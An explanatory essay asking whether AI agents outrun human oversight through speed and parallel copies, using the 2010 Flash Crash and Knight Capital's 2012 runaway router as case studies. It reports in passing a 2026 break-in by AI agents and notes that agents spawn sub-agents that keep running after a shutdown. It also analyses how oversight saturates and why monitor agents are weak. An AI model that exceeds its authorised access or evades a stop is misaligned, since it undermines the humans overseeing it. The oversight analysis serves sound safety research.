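# AI agents that act too fast, and in too many copies, for people to stop

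## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes a series of actions without a person approving each one. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Self-driving cars and chess engines run on similar loops. In the newer agents, a large language model, the general-purpose technology behind chatbots, does the planning, so the same system can write code or negotiate with a supplier.

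The claim is that such agents bring a new kind of risk, because they act faster than people can intervene and because so many of them can run at once. Reid and colleagues call the resulting condition "oversight saturation", in which agents act "faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can keep up with". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, likewise refers to "superhuman speed and scale". The claim matters because most plans for the safe use of agents rely on a person who watches and can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override. Relevant events range from the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved no agents of this sort, to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a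 platform where developers share AI models.

### Outrunning reaction, outrunning attention

A system can act too fast for people to react, or run in too many copies for them to monitor, and either problem can occur without the other. If a trading program sends one ruinous order within a millisecond, a trader watching only that program still cannot stop it. If a thousand agents each answer one customer's email a minute, a clerk could read any single agent's replies as they appear, but not all of them. A larger staff would solve the second problem but not the first.

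"Machine speed" here means a pace set by computers, whether the microseconds of trading programs or the seconds an AI agent typically takes per step. An "instance" is one running copy of a model, and "parallel scale" is the number of instances acting at the same time. A company that has a trained model pays only for the computing to start another instance, so parallel scale is limited only by budget and hardware.

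The claim concerns how fast AI agents act and how many copies run, not how fast AI improves. If all progress stopped tomorrow, existing models would still act within seconds and in thousands of copies. Rapid progress, on the other hand, could produce a model that waits for a person at every step. Knowing whether governments can keep up with new models over months and years would not help an operator determine whether she can halt a process that is already running.

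### How long a response takes

Two lengths of time determine whether people can stop an agent soon enough to prevent harm. The intervention window runs from the start of a harmful process to the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the harm. The response time is how long people take to notice the problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and make the stop take effect. When the response time is longer than the window, people can't prevent the harm, however good their decisions are.

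Nuclear safety analysts already use this comparison. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes a method that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff developed for estimating how often plant operators will fail at a task. It divides the operators' work into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination between teams when several are involved. It separately estimates the chance that people make a mistake despite having enough time and the chance that they need more time than is available. The overall chance of failure is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each.

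Some invented numbers show why it matters to separate operator errors from running out of time. Suppose operators err 5% of the time when they have enough time, and run out of time in 90% of cases. They fail about 90.5% of the time. Training that halves their errors lowers this only to about 90.3%, because most failures come from running out of time. A change to the plant that cuts the chance of running out of time to 10% lowers the failure rate to 14.5%, even without the training.

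Human reflexes are the smallest part of the problem, though discussions of machine speed often turn to them. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays. An earlier study of 107,413 people, which the paper lists for comparison, found 261. So a person takes about a quarter of a second to react when they know what is going to appear, know what to do about it and already have a finger on the button.

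Real emergencies offer none of that. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had learned to do. The sociologist Charles Perrow credits a newcomer's insight, about two hours into the accident, with preventing the whole core from melting. Two hours is nearly thirty thousand times as long as a quarter of a second. The control room was full of trained people who knew that something was wrong, and they spent almost all of that time trying to diagnose it.

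Each stage of stopping an agent has its own source of delay. Operators who are out of practice take longer to notice a problem. Mitchell and colleagues apply to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does unaided, the more its operator loses her skill and her grasp of the situation, so she is least ready when she is finally needed. Diagnosis is slow because, as Reid and colleagues note, the record of what happened is scattered across the working memories of several agents. A decision requires authority as well as knowledge. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer's approval is a formality without usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. Finally, an agent can start other agents and give them work, and these may keep running unseen if the operator shuts down only the first.

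### Harm before the stop

A simple formula ties these terms together:

harm before the stop = actions per instance per second × number of instances × average harm per action × response time

If 1,000 agents each act once every 10 seconds, together they take 100 actions a second. If people need ten minutes to stop them, the agents take 60,000 actions first. If people could stop them at the speed of a reflex, a quarter of a second, the agents would take 25. A single agent would take 60 actions in the ten minutes.

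The formula is crude. It assumes a fixed number of instances, but a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, keeps multiplying while people diagnose the problem, so the number must be averaged over the whole response time. The formula also spreads harm evenly over actions, though one leaked password can do more harm than ten thousand other actions. Lastly, the number of instances should include only those that go wrong. If each of the 1,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of a fault, about ten will misbehave. If they all share the fault because they share a model, all 1,000 will misbehave at the same time. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they have a model, code or data in common.

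Speed and number enter the formula in the same way, so ten agents taking a hundred actions a second do as much as a thousand agents taking one. They differ when people try to check the actions as they happen, and a theorem about queues shows how. It is called Little's law, after John Little, who proved it in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) illustrates it with a supermarket. The average number of customers in the shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. This holds whether they arrive evenly or in a rush, and whatever order the tills serve them in.

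Here the customers are actions awaiting review. The 1,000 agents produce 100 actions a second. If a person takes 30 seconds to review each one, which is not long to judge a change to a database, then 3,000 actions are under review at any moment, and that requires 3,000 reviewers working at once. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts takes 9,000 people, before allowing for days off.

Fewer reviewers are needed if every agent must wait for approval before it takes its next step. Each cycle then lasts 40 seconds instead of 10, the flow drops to 25 actions a second, and 750 reviewers suffice, but the agents run at a quarter of their speed. Human control over a large number of agents is therefore possible in principle, and the obstacles are money and patience. Reid and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They would set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slow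 the system, pause the less important agents or hire more reviewers. *Regulating AI Agents* points out the difficulty that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth buying.

When agents produce more than people have time to review carefully, the failure is hard to see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the review of AI output, starts from the constraint that the number of outputs times the review time for each can't exceed the time reviewers have. With less time per item, reviewers become more lenient and less reliable. Suppose agents take 360,000 actions an hour and 1% are wrong, which is 3,600 errors. Careful reviewers who catch 90% report 3,240 errors and miss 360. Hurried reviewers who catch half report 1,800 and miss 1,800. Because the hurried reviewers report fewer errors, a manager who looks only at the reports would conclude that the agents had improved. Mitchell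 and colleagues describe this effect on people as approval fatigue, in which users click through one request after another and stop reading them.

Agents can read faster than people, so they could do the reviewing instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that the monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies a problem but does not itself prevent it. These objections are weaker against plain software that enforces a fixed limit, because it involves no judgement and can block an action outright. Many proposals for stopping agents rely on this kind of software.

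### Tight coupling

The idea that some processes leave nobody time to step in is much older than AI agents. Perrow gave it its best-known form in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. He called such systems tightly coupled, borrowing a mechanical term for two items with "no slack or buffer or give" between them, as quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that in these systems delays are impossible, the steps have to come in one order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare supplies and staff are few. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate the part that fails, whereas a university is loosely coupled because someone can take over a sick teacher's class and a dean can retract a bad decision.

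What Perrow called a normal accident requires a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. In a complex system, small failures can interact in ways the designers never foresaw. Tight coupling makes processes fast and fixed, which calls for central decisions because only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity calls for decisions on the spot, by people close enough to understand the unforeseen interactions. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and he concluded that some of the most dangerous systems should not exist.

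Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his pessimism. They argue that engineers can deliberately loosen a system's coupling, and that air traffic control is safe because engineers did so. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow's account partly supports them, since it allows for buffers in tightly coupled systems if designers build them in beforehand. A circuit breaker, a preset rule that automatically pauses activity when it crosses a limit, is such a buffer.

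How tightly an agent is coupled depends on how people set it up. An agent that drafts a letter for a person to read tomorrow has a night of slack. That slack disappears when its output goes straight to another agent, or when it can send money or publish code directly. People choose these arrangements, usually for efficiency, and could change them.

### What to ask of each case

To find out what an event shows about the claim, one needs answers to four questions.

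1. How long did people have? The end of the intervention window is often harder to date than its beginning, because a process can run on long after its harm has become unavoidable.
2. How many actors took part, and how alike were they? Numbers alone mean little. Ten thousand different programs may offset one another's errors, where ten thousand copies of one program repeat the same error. Reid and colleagues add that many agents can reach the same decision at the same moment from a common signal, with no coordination at all.
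3. What stopped it? It might have been a person, a circuit breaker, or a kill switch, meaning a device for stopping a system altogether that a person or a program operates. Some processes end only because they have nothing left to damage.
4. Could anyone undo the harm? If an exchange can cancel a bad trade, the window in effect stays open after the trade. Once an action crosses into another organisation, however, the one that took it cannot reverse it alone, and has to rely on goodwill, contracts or courts, none of which work at machine speed.

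The answers may show that agents are dangerous without showing that the danger is new in kind. People already have safeguards against processes too fast for them to stop. An electrical fault can start a fire before anyone reaches the switch, so a fuse cuts the power automatically. A risk is therefore new in kind only if neither a human response nor a safeguard set in advance could contain it. If people were too slow to stop an agent but a simple limit on orders or spending would have worked, the risk was not new in kind, and the missing limit was an ordinary engineering failure.

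A brake can fall short in several ways. Somebody has to set its limit beforehand, but Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. The brake must measure the right thing, which is hard when a thousand agents each do something permissible and the harm lies in the total. It must also sit where the agents cannot switch it off, and trip before the first irreversible step. *Regulating AI Agents* gives irreversible actions as one reason kill switches and rollbacks may not always be effective against agents. Any of these failures could make the strong claim true. For a given case, though, history can refute the claim more easily than confirm it, because one workable brake would refute it and nobody can try them all.

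## The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 900 points in less than five minutes. It regained most of the loss in the next fifteen minutes, and the event is now called the Flash Crash. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling, and prices moved faster than anyone could explain them. A circuit breaker ended the steepest part of the fall by pausing trading for five seconds. Other safeguards failed, and some made things worse.

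The main official account is a joint report by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the report was released on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash.

### Order books, liquidity and futures

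An exchange keeps an order book for each product it trades, listing the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, ranked by price. A trader can send a limit order, which names the worst price she will accept and may wait in the book, or a market order, which takes the best offers already there. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.00. A market order to sell 300 shares uses up all three offers and leaves the price 10% lower, although nothing about the company has changed.

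Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price much, and it depends mostly on how many orders are waiting near the current price. Traders can cancel those orders at any moment, so liquidity can vanish before anyone sells anything. Much of it comes from intermediaries, who buy from people in a hurry to sell, resell soon afterwards and earn a small margin. High-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, do a large part of this buying and reselling, and they don't want to hold what they buy for long.

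The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Each E-mini contract pays out in cash at $50 times the index, and so was worth about $50,000 at the time (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash*). It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Arbitrageurs, who buy in whichever market is cheaper and sell in the more expensive one, keep its price in line with the prices of the shares themselves. Their trades also spread a fall in the E-mini's price to shares in New York within moments.

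### The afternoon

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets since the morning, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, reportedly Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholding against further falls. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

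Trading volume that afternoon was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, though it is usually a fair one. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts, along with arbitrageurs and some longer-term investors. The 16 high-frequency accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Once they had bought as many as they wanted, they sold, often to each other. The regulators' staff found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect.

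The selling program treated trading volume as demand, even when traders were passing the same few contracts back and forth. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it would sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute of 100,000. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the staff, the same company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of similar size, when it used human traders as well as programs that took account of price and time.

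By 2:45:28 the program had sold 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. In that second the exchange's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini until 2:45:33. The price then steadied and rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

Individual shares went on falling. Many trading firms had limits in their systems that stopped the programs when prices moved too far, so that staff could look at the situation first. These safety measures were prudent for each firm, but so many firms stopped trading at once that buyers disappeared from hundreds of stocks.

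When a stock moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading, by switching the stock from automatic trading to an auction for anything from a fraction of a second to a minute or two. Rival exchanges had no such rule and kept trading the same stock. In its own account of the day, CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, examined three stocks that New York had slowed: Procter & Gamble, 3M and the consultancy Accenture. Orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and all three stocks kept falling while the futures were already recovering. Accenture shares sold for one cent at 2:47:54.

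A price of one cent was possible because some firms kept token offers to buy in the book, far from any realistic price, to satisfy a duty to quote. When the real buyers left, market orders were filled at these token prices. Some of the sellers were ordinary savers who had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share drops below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but smaller departures stood, so someone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price, for example, had no sale cancelled.

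### The dispute over the cause

The staff report began its account with the fund's sale, though Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed on its release that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) also blamed the nervous market and the arbitrage that spread the shock. The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected more strongly in a statement of 1 October, pointing out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling.

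Those percentages are correct, but trading volume is a poor measure here because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. A better measure is the number of contracts that needed a buyer willing to keep them, which Kirilenko and colleagues calculated from records of every trade. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Most of the remainder went to traders who probably bought futures and sold shares against them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market in New York. The shortfall of buyers is close to the 35,000 contracts that the program had sold by then, so it is hard to see the program's selling as incidental.

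Nanex, a market data firm, disagreed with the regulators on other grounds, which *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises. Nanex argued that the program waited for buyers to come to it and never pushed the price down, and that it sold most of its contracts after the low point. On the first claim, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the same sale and found that half the orders were market orders, which do push the price down. The second claim agrees with the official figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause. That doesn't rule out the program as a cause, because the 35,000 contracts it had already sold were several times what the intermediaries would hold.

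Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders caused the crash, or at least panicked during it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded over the three preceding days, labelled the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders, and measured second by second how these traders' holdings moved with the price. They found no statistically significant difference in this relationship between the fall and the earlier days. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change among the fast traders. The regulators' report also drew on an early version of this work, so the two accounts are less independent than they look.

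According to this result, the fast traders did not panic, but their ordinary behaviour still did harm. On a normal day they tended to take the last orders available at a price just before it moved. They made 34% of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of the last hundred before a price rise. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts into a market with hardly any buyers, and the price dropped further. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite the case as a warning about AI trading agents, since every component can behave as designed while the components together do damage.

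In a paper also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen looked for the cause in the way American trading is split among many exchanges. They argue that arbitrageurs normally link these exchanges, so that a seller on one can reach buyers on all of them. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller can reach only the buyers on that one exchange. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the work for general readers reports that prices of the same stock on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the first stocks to drift were the first to fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The drift could also have been an early symptom of the same shortage of buyers.

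In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. His program had kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price, moving them as the price moved so that nobody could accept them. The prosecutors said these made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders in the book. Other traders who saw them would expect the price to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but it is less clear whether he helped to cause the crash. He withdrew the orders at about 2:40, before the steepest drop, and he had used the same methods on many days without a crash. Researchers who reconstructed the whole order book millisecond by millisecond judged it highly unlikely that his orders had set off the crash.

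None of these explanations requires a process that people were physically too slow to stop. The company could have switched off its own program at any point in the thirteen and a half minutes between the start of the fund's sale and the pause, but it let the program finish. Outsiders had no authority to stop the program and could not have identified it, because the exchange shows traders the orders in the book but not who placed them. As at Three Mile Island, most of the response time went to working out what was happening. A price limit in the program would have been an ordinary precaution, and the company's earlier sale had one in some form.

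### Crashes that last less than a second

While investigating the Flash Crash, Nanex found that single stocks regularly crashed or shot up, and often recovered, within a second or so. It counted an event if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, about a dozen every trading day. The paper was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

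Johnson and colleagues used chess as their human benchmark. A grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, nearly three times as long as a simple reaction takes, because she has to understand what she sees. The sizes of price events longer than about a second followed a power law, a regular pattern in which large events are rarer than small ones in a fixed proportion. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter and shorter events. They took this as a sign that below a second people drop out of the market and only machines compete.

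One theory of why a machine market should have larger price swings uses a model in which *N* traders all watch the same recent price history, recorded as *m* ups and downs. Each trader follows the best of a few strategies, and the model contains 2^(m+1) distinct strategies in total. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders do the same thing and their orders largely cancel out, so the typical price swing grows roughly in proportion to the square root of *N*. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders must share a strategy and buy or sell together, so the swing grows in proportion to *N*.

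With 1,000 traders who remember ten price moves, 2,048 strategies are possible, and the paper's formulas give a typical swing of about 23 units. If the traders remember only three moves, 16 strategies are possible and the swing is between 144 and 204 units, six to nine times as large. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs have to be simple and can use little history, so they resemble the traders with short memories. Speed would then make programs act alike even if nobody copied anyone's code. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a university press release, Johnson called the result a "cyber mob".

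Golub and colleagues, replying to the 2012 version, found a more ordinary explanation for most cases than this mechanism, which would matter a great deal for AI agents if it explained the data. US rules require an exchange to pass an order on if another exchange shows a better price. A trader can avoid the delay with an intermarket sweep order, which tells one exchange to execute at once while the trader sends orders for the better prices elsewhere. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange. After matching those prices, the trader may send the rest of a large order to a single exchange, where it executes at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges still have good offers just below their best.

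Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010 and traced 3,726 of them, or 72%, to sweep orders or to the automatic forwarding of orders between exchanges. In one event, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in the fall, 57 were marked as sweeps, so it looks more like the work of one seller in a hurry than of many sellers.

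Later data support the same conclusion. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US stocks. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day in January, when investors who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. In many events, nearly all of the price movement came from a single jump in the quoted price. The biggest jumps came with the smallest trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices had begun to widen beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders after traders cancel theirs, whether those traders are people or machines. Programs reacting to each other would be expected to trade heavily, but most of these events happened when there was little trading.

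Johnson and colleagues had admitted that deciding between explanations would require data on who made each trade. They also suggested that the events were tiny fractures foreshadowing the financial crisis, because bank shares had the most of them. This suggestion is weak, since bank shares were also the most volatile in those years.

Under either explanation, no person could have intervened, which is the more useful finding for the claim about AI agents. These thousands of events left people even less time to intervene than the Flash Crash did, but they have done far less damage because each affects one stock and the amounts traded are small. Prices often don't recover fully within the next hundred trades, so somebody loses money, but *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) notes that many market participants had stopped tracking such events because there were so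 many. A process can be far too fast for people to stop and still be tolerable, provided that each failure stays small and separate.

### New brakes, and the morning they misfired

In 2010 the United States already had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but it wasn't triggered on 6 May. It required a 10% fall in the Dow, which the index didn't quite reach, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10% fall no longer triggered a halt anyway. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any single stock that moved too far. The first version, from June 2010, paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause came only after the bad trade had happened, and one mistaken trade could trigger it.

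Its replacement, limit up–limit down, began in 2013 and blocks trades at extreme prices before they happen. A computer averages each stock's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, 5% either side for large companies and wider for smaller or cheaper stocks. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody on any exchange may trade them below $95 or above $105. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange where the stock is listed declares a five-minute pause, which every other exchange must observe. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not fall to one cent in one step, and a slowdown on the New York Stock Exchange would no longer send orders to other exchanges.

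The rule for the whole market also changed, and it now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American stocks opened sharply lower and set off the brake that pauses trading in a single stock. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a company's stock. A fund should be worth about as much as its basket, and specialist traders keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

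That morning, many shares in New York had not opened yet and others were paused, so nobody could say exactly what the baskets were worth or sell the shares in them as protection. The specialists offered low prices for the funds or none at all. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% while the index itself was down about 5%, and the fall triggered a pause in the fund's trading. Trading reopened at too low a price, which became the centre of the new price band. As the fund climbed back towards its proper value, it hit the band's upper edge and paused again, so a rule meant to stop false prices was keeping the fund's price too low.

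Each pause followed the rule, but the rule applied to one stock at a time, which was a mistake because hundreds of prices were linked. The exchanges later changed the procedure for reopening a stock so that a pause can continue, with a widening range of permitted prices, until buyers and sellers agree on a price.

### Why five seconds were enough

Stop Logic, which triggered the Chicago pause, halts trading when waiting stop-loss orders are about to set each other off and carry the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points, or a little over half a percent. The pause did not require anyone to identify the roles of the mutual fund, the hot potato trading or Sarao, whom investigators took almost five years to charge. The measure had been tried before, and similar pauses happened at least 77 times across CME's markets in 2010, eight of them in stock-index products.

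During the five-second pause, traders could still send, change and cancel orders, but none could execute. The high-frequency traders could not pass contracts on, and buyers had time to place new bids in an empty order book. The exchange then restarted with an auction, as it does each morning, to collect all the orders and find one price for them. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since prices may already have been low enough to attract buyers anyway. But the fund's program sold another 40,000 contracts while the price rose, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery.

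CME's pause in E-mini trading worked partly because the E-mini traded only there, so orders could not move to another exchange. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, orders went to other exchanges instead. The limit up–limit down rule addresses this by applying to every stock exchange, which is possible because the SEC regulates them all.

Buyers could also compare the price with the one at 2:30. The companies in the S&P 500 had not become 5% less valuable in five minutes, so the lower price looked like a bargain. A pause gives such buyers time to act, but only if they exist. On 16 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide rule halted trading almost as soon as the market opened, but the index still finished the day 12% down because the bad news was real. In August 2015, trading pauses hid the prices that traders needed for comparison.

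Finally, the worst of the harm was reversible. In 2010 a share trade took three business days to settle, so no money or shares had moved when the exchanges cancelled the 20,000 extreme trades. The exchanges knew both parties to every trade and had the authority to cancel it. They use that authority sparingly, and two years later they did not cancel most of the trades that ruined the brokerage firm Knight Capital.

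## Runaway software inside one company, from Knight Capital to coding agents

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had combined with another firm, GETCO. Unlike most of those caught up in the 2010 crash, Knight owned the program causing the losses, and its staff could have switched it off themselves.

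The main account of that morning is the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### One server in eight

The program was an order router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, which Knight called the parent, and split it into smaller child orders for whichever exchanges had shares for sale. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders of 100. A router like this has to count the shares it has already bought and stop when it reaches the parent order's total.

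SMARS still contained the code of an old feature, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The change had broken Power Peg, and if anything switched it on, it would send child orders without end.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new trading program for small investors. Knight wrote code to handle these orders in place of Power Peg. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag would now switch on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

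When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid succession, whether or not the customer already had the shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. Over the 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

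### Time to react, too little to diagnose

Knight had a warning before the first bad trade. At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in account 33, where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Several kinds of trade went into that account, so nobody could quickly tell where the new trades had come from. The main monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened and raised no alarm. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged on busy mornings, and its figures that day were wrong.

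The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was reasonable, since the usual remedy when a system fails just after an update is to go back to the previous version. But without the new code, flagged orders set off Power Peg on those seven servers too, turning a fault on one machine into a correlated failure on all eight.

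The loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The early minutes probably cost less than the later ones, because the failed repair added more faulty servers. Knight's buying also pushed up the prices it paid, and it would later have to sell those shares without its own buying to support the price. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and prices moved by more than 10%.

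Even at the average rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and stopping after one minute to about $10 million. Knight could survive a loss of that size. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices using test data.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to react, but they spent it on diagnosis. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause in 2010 had also worked without a diagnosis. But the router, SMARS, carried at least 1% of all trading in American listed shares, so disconnecting it meant cutting off service to many customers, and Knight had no rule on when a technician should disconnect it. The SEC concluded that the firm had needed clear guidance on this.

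### The market access rule

Knight was already legally required to have an automatic limit. The SEC had proposed its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010, a few months before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The SEC was mainly worried that some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, 120,000 orders worth $720 million will have gone out.

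The rule therefore requires brokers to check each order before it leaves the firm. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must keep control of these checks, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

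Knight checked customers' orders in the systems that received and managed them, before the orders reached SMARS, so those checks could not catch a fault that arose in the router itself. One price limit carried over to the child orders, but it did not apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, such as the 212.

Account 33 had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end of the 45 minutes, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of stocks it did not own, a total of $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a working $2 million limit would have tripped within a second, and at the slower pace of a single faulty server, it would have tripped within a few seconds. Knight lost about seven cents for each dollar of these positions, so at the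 same ratio a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on losses.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then. The firm's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and found them adequate, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, a little more than one minute's losses, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

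Firms also have to choose their limits well. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that some firms set limits that make no sense for their business. Others raise a limit during the day without approval, or don't make sure it is later restored. A limit that is too low blocks good trades and tempts people to raise it, while one that is too high never blocks anything.

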